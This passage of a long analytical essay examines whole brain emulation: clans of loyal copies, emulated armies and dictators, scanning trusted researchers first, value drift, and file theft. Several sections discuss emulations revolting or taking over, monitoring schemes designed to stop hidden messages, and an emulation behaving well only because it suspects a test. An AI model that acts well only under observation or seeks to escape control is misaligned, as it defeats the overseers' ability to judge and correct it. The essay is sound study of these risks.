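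The example also assumes that retaliation stops at 90%. A superorganism cares about its aims even if its members don't care about themselves, and it would lose everything if it lost its last saved state or its last working computer. Hanson suggested in 1994 that selection would favour emulations that are roughly neutral about risk over the long term. A risk-neutral group that already held half the world's wealth would attack only if it thought it had a better than even chance of taking the rest, and it would need better odds if the war was likely to destroy much of that wealth. Such a group would be a frightening neighbour, but the risk of losing everything could still deter it.

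The example also requires that everyone whose survival matters to the attacking government be a copy. A country with 50 million biological people would lose 45 million of them, and a biological dictator without a good bunker would face the same 90% risk of dying. The example fits a country that superorganisms run in their own interest. A human ruler with an obedient copied army would still have a personal reason to avoid the war, although that army would be less likely than a human one to stop it.

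### Why national limits might not last

A country could forbid superorganisms, for example by giving every copy a right not to be deleted. Shulman expected such a ban to lower output considerably. He thought that output on tasks shorter than an hour could rise severalfold if each task began with a fresh copy of a mind saved at its most alert, and that copy was deleted afterwards. A country with a ban would give up that gain, and it could not run large training experiments in which the failed copies are deleted.

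A country with a ban would grow more slowly than a rival without one. Shulman thought an emulation economy might double in size every few weeks. Suppose two countries start out equal, and one doubles its output every four weeks while the other, because of its ban, takes eight. After 24 weeks the first has grown 64-fold and the second eightfold, so the first is eight times as large. If they grew at 6% and 3% a year instead, the first would take about 72 years to get that far ahead.

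Shulman expected other countries to respond by dropping their own limits. If they didn't, the leading country could spread its values as its influence grew, or use its lead to disarm them. A ban would also need enforcement at home. He suspected this would take emulated police officers, who might themselves have to be superorganisms for their values to stay fixed.

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, had already made the argument in a more general form. A state can control which kinds of mind flourish inside its borders, but unless its rules also happen to maximise its output, selection starts again among states, and those that care least about anything except output win. Bostrom concluded that only a singleton could prevent this. Shulman agreed that the solution was some form of global governance, and thought rival states might build it by having copies from each side jointly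 inspect the others.

This argument depends most on the speed of growth. Writing on Econlib in 2016, Caplan said that the world economy would never double in a year, much less in a month, because there are too many political, economic, technological and social bottlenecks. One reader replied that an emulation needs only hardware, electricity, a building and a network connection, all of which could plausibly double every month. The closest real case is the stock of AI chips, which tripled in 2025, doubling about every seven and a half months. If a country without limits grew at that pace and one with limits took twice as long to double, an eightfold gap would take nearly four years to appear. The pressure would still be serious, but the slower country would have time to notice the gap and negotiate.

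The loss from a ban also depends on how much better superorganisms are than copies that value their own lives. Hanson thought the difference would be small.

### Hanson's reply on coordination

Hanson replied to Shulman in *Shulman On Superorgs*, on the blog Overcoming Bias. He observed that successful systems tend to have strong loyalty on a small scale and much less on a large one. For example, values are more unified within one brain than across a family, and within a team or firm than across a nation. Shulman's argument depends on emulations breaking this pattern.

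Hanson guessed that Shulman thought of a mind's values as something like a small file, easily copied into every part of a large organisation. He doubted that anyone could cleanly separate values from the rest of a mind. Groups that adapt to different conditions would probably come to want different things, and finding and correcting the differences could be expensive.

Replacing copies from one saved state prevents this drift, but Hanson thought it would greatly reduce innovation. If one copy spends a year learning to command tanks while another breaks codes, there may be no way to merge the two minds afterwards. If the superorganism keeps only one version, the copy that does best on average may be worse at each job than the specialist. Hanson also doubted that testing and selection could make copies much more loyal without weakening other traits, such as mental agility, because evolution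 and culture have long shaped people to work in loyal teams.

Hanson then argued that emulations could get most of the gains from coordination through the older means of property rights, contracts and trade. Farmers have long lived under rules that let them starve if their land produced too little, without having to become a superorganism. Emulations would have an advantage, because a copy could agree to the terms of its life before it existed, including that its life would end when it could no longer support itself. There would be some selection for people who accept such terms peacefully, but far less than loyal devotion to a superorganism would require. Hanson allowed that copies trained for the same range of tasks would coordinate a little better than people do now, but he saw no reason for this to extend to a whole civilisation.

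This reply is convincing for an economy but less so for armies and police. A contract between a landlord and a tenant works because courts and police enforce it, so a contract gives little protection when the police break the rules. No court could reliably punish a strong country for attacking a weaker one either, and Shulman's military cases are about situations like these.

A ruler also needs much less than a civilisation of identical minds. A reader of Hanson's post pointed out that the copies would only have to put the group's needs, as the chain of command expressed them, above their own lives, and could disagree about everything else. A thousand guards copied from one well-tested saved state could plausibly meet that condition for a week. The ruler could leave scientists and engineers free to learn and to differ, which would avoid most of the loss of innovation that worried Hanson.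 His objections are therefore much weaker against a clan that only staffs the armed forces than against one that does every job.

### Would emulations revolt?

Hanson wrote in 1994 that uploading had "no clear military implications" beyond the speed of the change and the general risks of any big change. He argued that making soldiers cheaper does not determine whether attack is cheaper than defence, or how fast a country can build up its forces compared with its economy. Both points still seem right, but he did not consider an army that a ruler could reset every week to keep it loyal.

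Hanson considered whether emulations might seize power for themselves, and thought it unlikely if they were part of ordinary society. He compared them to short people, who could in principle rise up and kill everyone tall. They don't, partly because another group, such as blond people, might be the next victims, and partly because some of their best friends are tall. Revolts and wars are more common between groups that live apart, such as neighbouring nations, ethnic minorities under foreign rulers, or slaves and their owners. Hanson therefore wanted emulations to live and work among biological people, and to lend and trade through the same institutions. He warned against banishing them to space or the seas.

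In his 2016 post, Caplan drew the opposite conclusion about emulations with ordinary human personalities. He expected them to develop a separate identity and social life within a few of their own generations, and then to do "terrible things" to the first biological humans they met, possibly including genocide. The emulations would vastly outnumber the humans, who would own most of the wealth and no longer do any useful work.

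Hanson's plan for integration might work for the first emulations but fail for their much faster successors. At five times human speed, roughly the limit for 2026-style hardware, an hour's conversation with a biological friend would feel like five hours to an emulation, which would be tedious but bearable. At a thousand times human speed, it would feel like about six weeks, and few friendships would survive that.

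Copies might also find a revolt much easier to organise than short people would. Copies recently started from the same saved state could reach the same decision at the same time without communicating, and each would have good reason to expect the others to join in.

Integration would also protect people from their own government. Soldiers are most likely to refuse an order to shoot when they have relatives and neighbours in the crowd. A ruler who wanted obedience would therefore keep copied soldiers away from everyone else, which would be easy because a new copy knows only the people its original knew before the saved state was made. Such a ruler might see this separation as good security, although Hanson thought it would encourage a revolt.

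### Why such rule might last

Totalitarian governments try to control nearly every part of life, and the best-known ones did not last long. In his 2008 essay, Caplan asks whether this was luck. Nazi Germany fell only because it lost a war, and Caplan sees no sign of serious opposition to Hitler at home. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died. Their systems were most secure during the famines, when conditions were worst, and began to loosen when conditions were comparatively good.

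Caplan attributes the weakening of totalitarian regimes to changes of leader. Khrushchev released most of the slave labourers and killed far fewer people than Stalin had. Deng Xiaoping let Chinese farmers run what were effectively private farms. Gorbachev's moderate reforms led to the collapse of the Soviet Union, which Caplan thinks the party could have avoided by considering only hard-liners for the job. In each case a new leader was unwilling to keep accepting the harm the old system did. The greatest danger to such a regime is therefore a secret sceptic who rises to the top of the ruling party, and closer surveillance of the public does little to prevent that.

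Emulation, which Caplan's essay doesn't mention, could combine several of the technologies that worried him. He thought brain scans might expose sceptics inside the party, drugs or genetic selection might make people docile, and Stalin and Mao would probably still be in power if they could have stayed in peak condition forever. An emulated leader wouldn't age, and if the leader's views began to soften, loyal colleagues could restart an earlier saved state. When Caplan summarised the essay on Econlib (2005), one reader suggested that cloning might solve the problem that a dynasty's heirs rarely match its founder. Unlike a clone, which would share only the founder's genes, an emulation would have the founder's memories and ambitions.

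On this account, the most important copies would be those in the leadership, and few would be needed. A hundred copies of one reliable hard-liner might be enough. If the technology existed, a few of the largest states could afford that many even at 2026 prices.

An emulated dictator would be newly vulnerable to whoever ran the computers, since they could restore the dictator from a saved state that was easier to persuade. The dictator's colleagues would then fight for control of the computers instead of over the succession. Copies of a trusted officer could guard the computers, but whoever decided when to replace the guards, and from which saved state, would hold the real power.

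Caplan's other explanation for change is comparison with the outside world. Senior officials in the Soviet Union and China could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier, and lost faith in their own system. A regime can cut itself off, as North Korea did, but it then stops learning from others and falls behind. A government of frequently replaced copies would face the same trade-off, because resetting officials to an old saved state would protect their beliefs but erase what they had learned. Copies that didn't fear deletion might be better than human officials at reporting bad news. Caplan points out that people in totalitarian states are afraid to report it, so Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. But a government of near-identical minds could all miss the same warning signs.

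A totalitarian state with no rivals could survive even if it stagnated. Caplan therefore considers a world government the most dangerous political development, and thinks that a world divided among a few totalitarian states would also be fairly stable. He estimates the chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand.

| Assumption | Caplan's probability |
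|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Cheap, accurate genetic screening for personality, with parents free to choose | 3% |
| The same screening under extensive government regulation | 10% |
| As many independent countries in a thousand years as now | 0.1% |
| Only one country left | 25% |

Caplan admits these are guesses, but they show what he thinks matters. His estimate is 250 times higher with one country than with many, and roughly three times higher if government rather than parents controls screening.

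This puts him at odds with Bostrom and Shulman, who see a singleton as the way to stop competition from producing minds that nobody today would value. Shulman thought superorganisms would make a singleton easier to create. He accepted that this would raise the risk of a singleton with terrible aims while lowering the risk from unrestrained competition. Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people better than the present system. Caplan replied that it might well begin as a democracy, but if it later turned totalitarian, no free country would be left outside it.

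Bostrom also suggested that one country might use a technical breakthrough to subdue the rest. Caplan thought modern communications would prevent anyone from keeping such a monopoly for long enough to do this. With emulation, how long a monopoly lasts depends on whether rivals can steal the file or have to scan a brain of their own, as does Hanson's estimate of a one-year lead.

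## Whether scanning trustworthy people first would make it safe

If the first emulation could give its holder a lasting advantage, the character of the person copied matters a great deal. Some people who worry about advanced AI therefore favor emulating a small group of carefully chosen people first, often AI safety researchers, and giving them time to guide what follows. The group would study the dangers of more powerful AI at high speed and might also oversee how everyone else used emulation.

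Anna Salamon made much of the case for this in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk about joint work with Shulman. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. Salamon did not expect a world of emulations to last, because emulated researchers could design AGI faster than biological ones. She thought it would lead to something permanent, which might be totalitarianism, human extinction, or AI that rapidly improves itself with or without human control. She thought a good outcome was probably more likely if emulation came before AGI.

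Salamon's main reason was that emulation could allow more time for safety work. In a race to build AI, each competitor is tempted to skip that work. Emulations are more or less human, so people could design safeguards for them before the technology arrived. The leader could also get more done during its lead by running its emulations fast. Salamon's example was the atomic bomb, which the United States had four years before anyone else. At a thousand times human speed, a four-year lead would give emulated researchers the equivalent of four thousand years to work on safety.

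On 2026-style hardware, which allows about five times human speed, the same lead would give them 20 years. Hanson's lead of about one year would give them five. That is still useful, but rivals with ordinary AI systems could get a lot done during that year.

Salamon added that emulations would speed up as computers did, so the AI programs they studied would not seem to them to get faster. This helps only if newer machines run emulations faster, which network delays may prevent. She also suggested that people who didn't age and had already lived through one radical change might take future risks more seriously.

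Shulman's 2010 paper ended with more ambitious advice, which was to shape the character of early emulations through "careful selection, testing, and cultivation". Those emulations could then form superorganisms and a singleton, with values closer to human ones than those unrestrained competition would produce. Under this plan, copies of the chosen people might end up governing the world rather than only advising.

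### Who would choose them

Neither Salamon nor Shulman says who would choose the people to scan. It would probably be whoever paid for the scan, since nobody else could insist on a candidate. A funder has good reasons to avoid an unstable or dishonest person, but it also has reasons to prefer someone who shares its aims. A company that emulated a respected safety researcher might win the trust of regulators and clients while keeping the emulation file for itself.

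Safety researchers could choose candidates from among themselves, but that would give their own school of thought enormous influence. The candidates also have something to gain, especially if they are dying and the scan offers a chance of survival. An outside panel would have less at stake, but it would need the holder's cooperation to examine anyone, and the holder could look for another panel if it disliked the first one's judgment.

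The candidates might also be unusual people. The first scans would destroy the brain and might fail, so volunteers would be more willing than most to take risks. Vetting would involve running many copies of them, putting the copies through distressing tests and deleting them. Someone who agreed to that might be admirably devoted, or might not care much what happens to other minds. Most people would want someone cautious and compassionate in this role, but such a person has good reasons to refuse it.

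### When the copy is not quite the person

Vetting before the scan assesses only the original person. If the emulation is inaccurate, it may lack the qualities that person was chosen for.

The 2026 memo that estimated the cost of running an emulation also discusses how such errors might affect one. People who lose a lot of brain tissue to injury or surgery can often still think and speak, so moment-to-moment thought seems fairly robust. Learning and emotion are more sensitive. Changing a single amino acid in one enzyme, COMT, measurably affects how people think. Slightly wrong learning rules might therefore change an emulation's emotions and judgement, or push it into states that no living brain can reach. The memo treats it as quite possible that the emulation would be, in effect, drunk or insane.

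An emulation that had become a little more suspicious than the original person, or a little less bothered by other people's suffering, would be more dangerous than an obviously ill one that alarmed everyone, because it would still have the original's knowledge, reputation and way of speaking.

A team short of biological data might make this worse by using machine learning to fill the gaps, training the missing parts until the whole model performed well. But it is much easier to train a model to be useful than to train it to learn and care about things as one particular person did. The 2026 essay against emulation research describes a model that is just like a human for thirty seconds and then slowly becomes something else, because its learning rules are not human. Such a model might still pass an interview and do excellent work.

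The best reply is that a team can find many such faults while the emulation still has no power. It can test the method on mice, run the first human emulation in isolation and stop if something looks wrong. Faults that develop slowly are harder to guard against. Replacing copies before their views drift would not work for people guiding a long transition, who have to keep learning for months or years.

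### How a trusted mind might change

Even a perfect copy would live in a situation no human has experienced. 80,000 Hours lists inherited human motives as a possible advantage of emulation, but warns that they might not survive in an alien digital environment.

Loneliness could be one cause. Running several emulations together could remedy it, but the hardware would be expensive. Five people running at human speed would need 100,000 chips, while one person running at five times human speed would do as many hours of work on 20,000. A project with a limited budget would be tempted to run one person fast and alone.

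Emulations might also edit themselves. An emulation that had to solve a hard problem before a rival caught up would have a strong reason to want a better memory or less need for rest. Salamon thought emulations could in principle improve their minds this way, but warned that edited brains "can become inhuman fast". Each change would alter the mind that had to judge it, so an emulation that had become less cautious might see nothing wrong with becoming even less cautious.

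Selecting among copies would be more systematic. Shulman suggested that a team could educate copies in different ways, alter their software to mimic drugs, surgery or genetic changes, keep the best performers and repeat. He expected most software changes to leave the copies impaired or mentally ill, and a few to make them more productive. Competition could push everyone to adopt a change that raised output, even if it also raised the risk of insanity or altered the copies' values.

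The method tends to change values because skill is quicker to measure than values are. A team can test in an afternoon whether a copy writes better software, but may need months to notice that it has become colder. If each round of selection carried a 2% chance of an unnoticed change for the worse, the chance of at least one such change after 35 rounds would be slightly above half.

A careful team could leave long gaps between rounds, so that each improved generation had time to look for damage and refine the method. It could also stop after a modest gain and use the improved copies for safety research. These precautions would work well for a team with no competitors. With competitors, every team that could alter emulations would have to show the same restraint, because one that skipped the gaps would pull ahead. Safety from bad values is therefore easiest to achieve if a single project controls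 the technology, which would concentrate power even more.

### What research on power and character shows

If power corrupts, that would be a serious objection to relying on scanning trustworthy people first, because they would be vetted before they gained power. *The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025), a review in Psychological Bulletin, pooled results from 432 manuscripts and 269,534 participants. It tested a 2003 theory by Dacher Keltner and colleagues that power makes people attend to rewards and act freely, while a lack of power makes them watch for threats and hold back. The pooled results supported the theory. The effect on boldness was larger than the effect on caution, and it came mostly through people's feelings.

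*Why power makes people bolder* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2026), an account of the review from the lead author's university, reports that powerful people were more likely to help others and speak up, but also more likely to be aggressive, make risky decisions and commit sexual harassment. So the review doesn't show that power generally makes people worse. Tyler Sabey, the lead author, compares power to caffeine, saying it strengthens tendencies people already have. He advises companies to choose the right people or train them before giving them power, much as Shulman advised for emulations.

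Two Chinese reviews also found mixed effects. Zhu, He and Sun (2024), in *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior*, pooled 48 papers with 14,871 participants whom researchers had briefly made to feel powerful. They found no significant overall effect on whether people helped others, though the result depended partly on how visible the helping was. Wei and Jiao (2025), in *The behavioral theory of approach-inhibition of power*, covered 154 papers and separated holding a powerful position from feeling powerful. Feeling powerful made people less restrained. Holding a powerful position did too when it made people feel powerful, but it also directly made them more restrained, perhaps because real positions bring duties and scrutiny. If so, an emulation that felt powerful but answered to nobody would be the least restrained.

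Researchers writing for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, describe experiments on cheating. Their idea was that power makes people rely more on what they already think, so it should lead people who approve of cheating to cheat more and people who disapprove to cheat less. This is encouraging for the proposal to scan trustworthy people first, since it suggests that choosing a good person would still matter once that person had power.

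Even so, a well-chosen person could become too bold. The group would need to stop when unsure, admit mistakes and leave some things undone, and the reviews suggest that power weakens these habits. The plan would fail if a researcher who remained kind and honest grew confident enough to take a terrible risk on everyone's behalf.

Some of the apparent link between power and bad behaviour comes from the kind of people who seek power. Kim and Guinote (2021), in *Cheating at the Top*, studied dominance, a forceful and assertive way of dealing with others. In one study, 204 students rolled a die twice in private and won raffle tickets according to the numbers they reported. The more dominant students reported higher numbers, which suggests they lied more. In another study, 179 employees had to score 14 from five throws of a virtual die to qualify for better-paid work. The software always gave them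 12, but 63 claimed to have qualified.

The senior employees were more dominant on average. Seniority predicted cheating, but the link was no longer statistically significant once Kim and Guinote took dominance into account. The estimated effect of seniority fell by only about a sixth, so this study doesn't rule out that power matters too. It does suggest that a vetting team should be wary of anyone eager to go first. Questionnaires would be a poor way to find such people, because a candidate for a job this important would know which answers to give.

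Vetting for honesty may not be enough either. In an experiment reported by PsyPost (2014), John Antonakis and colleagues at the University of Lausanne tested people's honesty and then gave them control over payouts. They concluded that power can corrupt even honest people.

Other researchers have had mixed results when repeating these experiments. In many of them, participants recall a time when they had power, and researchers then measure what they do next. Galinsky, a psychologist at Columbia University, responded to doubts about this method with a paper reporting four experiments. The effects on confidence, disobedience and unethical behaviour shrank or reversed when participants found the memory hard to recall. That could explain some of the failed replications, but it also means that a small detail of the procedure can change the result. FORRT's *From Power to Inaction*, an entry in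 a catalogue of replications, records a student project that failed to replicate an experiment on power and mixed feelings, though a single failure is weak evidence about the whole field.

A larger problem is that these studies had people remember an old job or divide a few payments, which is very different from spending years with thousands of copies of yourself and no effective rival. Ajeya Cotra's *Does power corrupt?* looks at people who have held real power. She thinks power can distort their judgement because other people want favours and stop telling them the truth, a comfortable life becomes hard to give up, and getting or keeping power may require harmful acts. But she finds few clear examples of people who sought power to improve the world, and thinks many of them turned out fine. That is a small sample, and most of those people still faced elections, competitors, old age or some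 other limit that the first emulation might escape.

### If someone else holds the file

Scanning trustworthy people first would not protect anyone if someone untrustworthy controlled the copies. Salamon made this point in a joke about Big Brother, who could restart people from an earlier state to keep their goals as he wanted them.

Even a good person's refusal would be weak protection if their emulation could be restarted. Suppose whoever controls it tries a different argument, lie or threat on each fresh copy, and each attempt has a 1% chance of working. After a hundred attempts, there is about a 63% chance that at least one copy has agreed, believing it was doing the right thing. If each attempt takes an hour, all hundred would cost about $4 million at 2026 prices.

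Copies might also be slow to object. The review that Sabey led associates low power with fear, silence and holding back, and a copy whose employer can delete it would have very little power. A safety researcher hired for frank advice might give less of it as an emulation.

The best reply is to have the trusted people hold their own emulations, for example through a trust set up before the scan. Each emulation would then depend on outside trustees to run its computers, pay for them and refuse access to everyone else, so the trustees would have to be trustworthy too. This may still be an improvement, because several trustees with separate duties are harder to corrupt than one company.

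### A person or a well-studied AI system

Writers in 2026 disagree about whether even a successful trusted emulation would be worth having. The essay that opposes emulation research, because its partial results would speed up other AI, still concludes that the risks of a true emulation would probably be well worth taking. It accepts that an uploaded person would be very powerful and cut off from humanity, and could damage their own values or be corrupted by power. But it argues that a true emulation would start with human values and might be able to end the danger from other AI, which it considers already very great.

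The memo on running costs reaches a much less favourable conclusion. It argues that researchers would by then have a better view of an AI system's internals than of an emulation's, and would have put far more effort into designing and testing AI systems. Small chemical changes already alter personality. Making someone much cleverer would be a far bigger change, and its effects would probably be harder to understand than those of changing an AI system whose design researchers control. 80,000 Hours, by contrast, suggests that emulations might be easier to understand than other AI, because people have so much experience of understanding each other.

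Understanding people helps a colleague predict what an emulation will do in familiar circumstances, but it helps much less when the emulation runs at five times human speed among copies of itself. Access to an AI system's internals is useful in unfamiliar circumstances too, as long as researchers can interpret what they find.

The essay also compares emulation with an AI that would probably kill everyone, which makes even emulating a flawed human look attractive, whereas the memo compares it with an AI that researchers have studied closely and partly learned to control. The trusted-first plan loses most of its purpose if AI safety research goes well. If the research goes badly, the plan is much more appealing, but a dangerous AI may then arrive decades before the emulation does.

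### One person or several

A group has clear advantages over a single person. *In-Organization Ethics Power-Allocation Mechanisms and Members’ Decision-Making Behavior* describes an experiment in which participants with more balanced power were more honest, while those who had previously held power were more inclined to cheat to keep it. This was a laboratory game played for money, but the results fit the usual reason for dividing power in governments.

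Waiting to add other people could also be harmful because those who later joined the first emulation's world might come to accept abuses that an outsider would immediately object to. *Normative Acceptance of Power Abuse* (2025) reports an experiment with small communities in which one person could punish everyone else. Participants generally agreed that it was wrong for that person to contribute too little while forcing the others to contribute more, but those who had been subjected to this behaviour thought it less wrong than those who hadn't.

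A project could store the early scans and start all of a group's emulations together. Scanning five people at one brain a year would take five years on one set of equipment, and waiting that long would use up much of the lead that made the plan attractive. Running five emulations would cost about $200,000 an hour, or $1.75 billion for a full year, which a government could afford but most charities could not.

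Five safety researchers from the same institute might agree about most things and miss the same problems. A group with different politics, professions and nationalities would notice more problems, but it would also argue more and might be unable to act in an emergency. The members would need the power to check each other, which different opinions don't guarantee. If one member's copies ran the computers, the others' objections would have little effect.

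The joint inspection teams that Shulman proposed for rival states could also work within a group. The teams would run inside a program that anyone could inspect and that protected them from tampering. All the members would see the same information, and each would have an independent way to warn the outside world. Their messages would be short and public, so nobody could hide a code in them. Regularly resetting the monitors would stop them from passing on secrets they had learned. This would protect well against one member cheating, but much less well if all the members came to want the same thing.

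### What testers could check before copying

Before a scan, a team could interview the candidate every few months for years, record how they responded to difficult decisions, and ask old friends to keep some shared memories private for use in later questions. This record would show how much the person's judgement normally varied. After the scan, the team could ask the emulation similar questions and look for differences larger than the normal variation. A candidate with months to live could supply only a short record, and illness might have altered their answers.

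Slow changes would show up only in long runs, though a team could save time by running the emulation fast. The costs here are based on running it at five times human speed, with computers that cost $40,000 an hour.

| Period of the emulation's own life | Time the test takes | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 34 hours | $1.3 million |
| Three months | 18 days | $17.5 million |
| One year | 73 days | $70 million |
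| Ten years | Two years | $700 million |

A one-year test seems affordable next to a scan that cost billions. The team would want to run it several times from the same saved state, with different experiences each time, to see whether the person's values held up every time. But a ten-year test would use up all of a two-year lead.

Testers would find it hardest to learn how the emulation would behave with real power, since they would still be in control during any test. An emulated guard might believe a staged emergency was real, but an emulated safety researcher who had spent years thinking about how to test emulations would suspect a test immediately, and might behave well for that reason alone. The team could give the emulation limited responsibilities at first and extend them slowly, as employers do with new managers. That would give better evidence than any staged test, but only while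 the team could still take the responsibilities back.

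## Whether earlier arrival, open research and computer security would reduce the danger

Careful testing takes time that a project with close rivals may not have. The world would have more time if the first emulations were few and expensive, because mistakes would do limited harm while people learned how emulations behave. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2014), Eckersley and Sandberg looked for predictable features of the technology that could make it catastrophic, and for policies that could make it safer. They concluded that the danger probably depends on the order in which different lines of research succeed, and on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security.

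### Which technology arrives last

Nobody can run a human emulation until scanning, neuroscience and computers are all ready, so the date depends on whichever is ready last. Eckersley and Sandberg think emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because computers would be slower then, making its effects more gradual.

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, explored when emulation might arrive by simulating 100,000 futures. Each had random values for how much detail an emulation needs, how fast computers improve, how much a project can spend on them, and how long the scanning and neuroscience take. Of the futures in which emulation arrived, half had it before 2064 and only 2.4% before 2040.

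| Last to arrive | Share of futures | Share using other data on computer prices | What Sandberg expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers | 56% | 32% | Plenty of warning, as emulations of smaller animals work first |
| Scanning | 8% | 17% | Possibly a few brains used for many emulations |
| Neuroscience | 35% | 51% | A sudden breakthrough, perhaps in a field that people had stopped watching |

The model also calculated how many emulations $1 million of computers could run when emulation first worked. If computers were the last technology to be ready, the number was between 0.001 and 1. If scanning or neuroscience was last, the most typical futures allowed fewer than a thousand, but the top quarter reached several billion. The largest numbers came from futures in which the brain was unexpectedly simple, and Sandberg was unsure how plausible they were.

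He warned that the results mostly reflect his own guesses, and two of his simplifications now look doubtful. He ignored memory because he expected computers to have enough of it years before they had enough processing power. But in the 2026 estimate of running costs, storing a brain's data takes about four times as many chips as doing the arithmetic. Memory has also improved more slowly than processing, so computers may be more likely to arrive last than his model implies. But he also left out the price of a scan, which at $4 billion to $100 billion for one brain could easily make scanning arrive last in more than 8% of futures.

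Neuroscience could also come last. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* quotes the 2025 survey of the field as saying that recording from individual cells across the human brain will probably never be possible. Researchers would then have to work out the rules from animals and cultured cells, and nobody knows how long that would take.

Eckersley and Sandberg also make the weaker claim that it may be safer if people scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because the initial population of emulations would then be larger. Presumably scans would accumulate, and many different people could be emulated once neuroscientists understood brains well enough. If scanning came last, the first emulations might all be copies of one person.

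At present prices, the stock of scans would be small. Few funders would spend $4 billion on a scan they couldn't run. Preservation firms may have many brains in storage, but a facility that scans one a year would take a long time to scan them all. There would also be the least warning if neuroscience arrived last, and a more varied population of emulations might not make up for that.

Progress in one technology also affects the others. Asimov Press reports that PATHFINDER, Google's software for tracing neurons, can check about 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour. At that speed, checking a human brain within a year would take about two million copies of the software running at once. Because tracing a whole brain needs so much computing, a human scan is less likely to arrive long before cheap computers do.

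### One scan, released early or late

The hardware overhang grows if a scan is finished later, when computing is cheaper. A project that can spend $4 million an hour on computers could run 100 copies at the 2026 estimate of $40,000 an hour each. If it finished the same scan decades later, when a copy cost 40 cents an hour, it could run 10 million.

| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
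| Copies running | 100 | 10 million |
| Cost compared with a $50-an-hour programmer | 800 times as much | 125 times less |
| Work done, in full-time human workers | About 440 | About 44 million |
| Years of running one copy that cost as much as a $4 billion scan | 11 | 1.1 million |

After an early release, the world would still eventually reach 10 million copies, but only after a 100,000-fold fall in cost. That fall would take about 22 years at the rate supercomputers gained processing power between 2004 and 2024, or about 37 years at the rate they gained memory. In that time, a single scanning facility could scan 20 or 30 other people, and competitors could enter the market. Courts could hear the first cases while only a few hundred copies existed.

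After a late release, the main delay would be moving the file. A two-petabyte file takes almost two days to send over a 100-gigabit-per-second link. If every machine that received it passed it on, 24 rounds of copying would reach 10 million machines in about six weeks. Employers would need longer to find work for the copies, but hardly any legislature could respond in time.

Early release gives much less protection against a dictator, who might need only a hundred loyal copies, than against falling wages.

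### Whether delay would help

Hanson argued in 1994 that delaying emulation would make the outcome less equal. If politicians held it up, computers would keep improving, so the first emulations would be cheaper to copy and could run faster. The few people scanned first would have a larger advantage over everyone scanned later, and a handful of clans of copies could take most jobs. Hanson also thought a delayed transition might be more sudden, which would raise the risk of military and social instability, and he encouraged researchers to speed up the work.

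His argument assumes that copying gets cheaper faster than scanning does. In the example, the early scan costs as much as running one copy for 11 years, and the late scan costs as much as running one for 1.1 million years. If scanning had become 100 times cheaper in the meantime, the late figure would still be about 11,000 years. Scanning would have to get cheaper nearly as fast as computing to undo the effect, and much of scanning is physical work on tissue. But if governments slowed chip production as well as emulation research, there would be little or no overhang.

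Hanson noted that delay would probably have the opposite effect on nanotechnology, by which he meant machines that assemble products atom by atom. Ordinary manufacturing would keep improving, so these machines would be a smaller advance when they arrived. In 1994 nothing seemed likely to make emulation a smaller advance in the same way, because he assumed that human-level AI was far off. If AI systems already do most office work when emulation arrives, 10 million cheap emulated programmers will change the labour market much less. The argument against delay is therefore strongest if AI has stalled or governments have stopped it.

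He also doubted that a ban would work. If one country forbade emulation, another would develop it, so the ban would only delay the change. Even a world government might miss people who secretly made or copied emulations and hid them with cryptography.

The case for delay is that institutions need time. Sandberg wrote that adapting to emulation might take decades of early, worldwide effort. Courts would have to decide who can own a mind and whether a copy inherits anything. Inspectors would have to learn to tell what a data centre is running. Hanson's hope that most people could end up richer also depends on preparation. He suggested that they sell shares in their future wages, which would require markets that barely exist. Delay would also give engineers more time to make computers secure.

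People would have to use the extra years, though, and they often ignore a danger they can't see yet. Sandberg expected them to do so if neuroscience came last, since most people would think the field had been stuck for decades. Wiley's *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (2019) reports that he made a related point about AI at a 2019 workshop run by Carboncopies. He thought the worst case was a system that works well until it suddenly becomes dangerous and nobody can stop it, and he wanted people to encounter the dangers earlier, while they were manageable.

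An emulation that cost $40,000 an hour would be a warning of this kind, too expensive to replace many workers but hard for a government to dismiss. An early first emulation followed by slow growth seems more likely to protect jobs and give rivals time to catch up than a long wait followed by sudden growth. Anyone mainly worried about dictators, or about a badly made first emulation, has more reason to want delay.

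### Stealing the file

Slow growth would help less if someone could steal the emulation. A stolen emulation would already have all the original's skills and loyalties, and the thief would need only the software and enough computers to run it. The thief would not have to pay for a scan or wait for a suitable volunteer. Stolen plans for a weapon or a chip would still require engineers, materials and a factory.

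If an emulation file were stolen, the original holder would still have a copy and might not notice the theft for months. A competitor might want the file even without expecting to make much money from it, because having it would let the competitor undercut the original holder and wipe out its profit. If the file was of a trusted general or police commander, a foreign government could question fresh copies for as long as it liked, and the original holder would not know which secrets had been revealed.

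Hanson expected emulations to fear being stolen and to be "somewhat paranoid" about security. He suggested they might prefer physical bodies to life on someone else's network, with "skulls" that would self-destruct if anyone broke in or if the emulation gave the command. Without strong cryptography, they would also be wary of travelling over communication lines. He also thought emulations might need better ways to trust each other, because they might control their faces more consciously than people can, which would hide the usual signs of deception, and because a thief could torture one without leaving direct physical evidence.

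On 2026 hardware, an emulation would run on about 20,000 chips filling a building, and the building's owner would control any self-destruct switch meant to prevent theft. Destroying the running copy achieves nothing if a thief can take a backup from somewhere else, but an emulation without backups would die in a false alarm. Encryption can protect a stored or transmitted file, but the computer has to decrypt the data to run it, so a dishonest operator might still get at it. An emulation that belongs to a company would have no say in these precautions.

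The size of the file gives some protection for now. Sending two petabytes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take about six months, and a careful operator would notice the traffic. An employee could instead carry the file out on a hundred 20-terabyte drives, but the thief would then need a data centre to run it, which is hard to hide. Once a copy needs only a few chips, anyone with the file could run it in secret. Theft therefore gets more dangerous as hardware gets cheaper, which is another reason to think an early emulation would be safer than a late one.

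### Stealing the computers

Eckersley and Sandberg also worried about the theft of processor time. They concluded that emulation would be comparatively safe if owners of processor time could enforce their property rights, but more likely to destabilize relations between countries if processor time was easy to steal.

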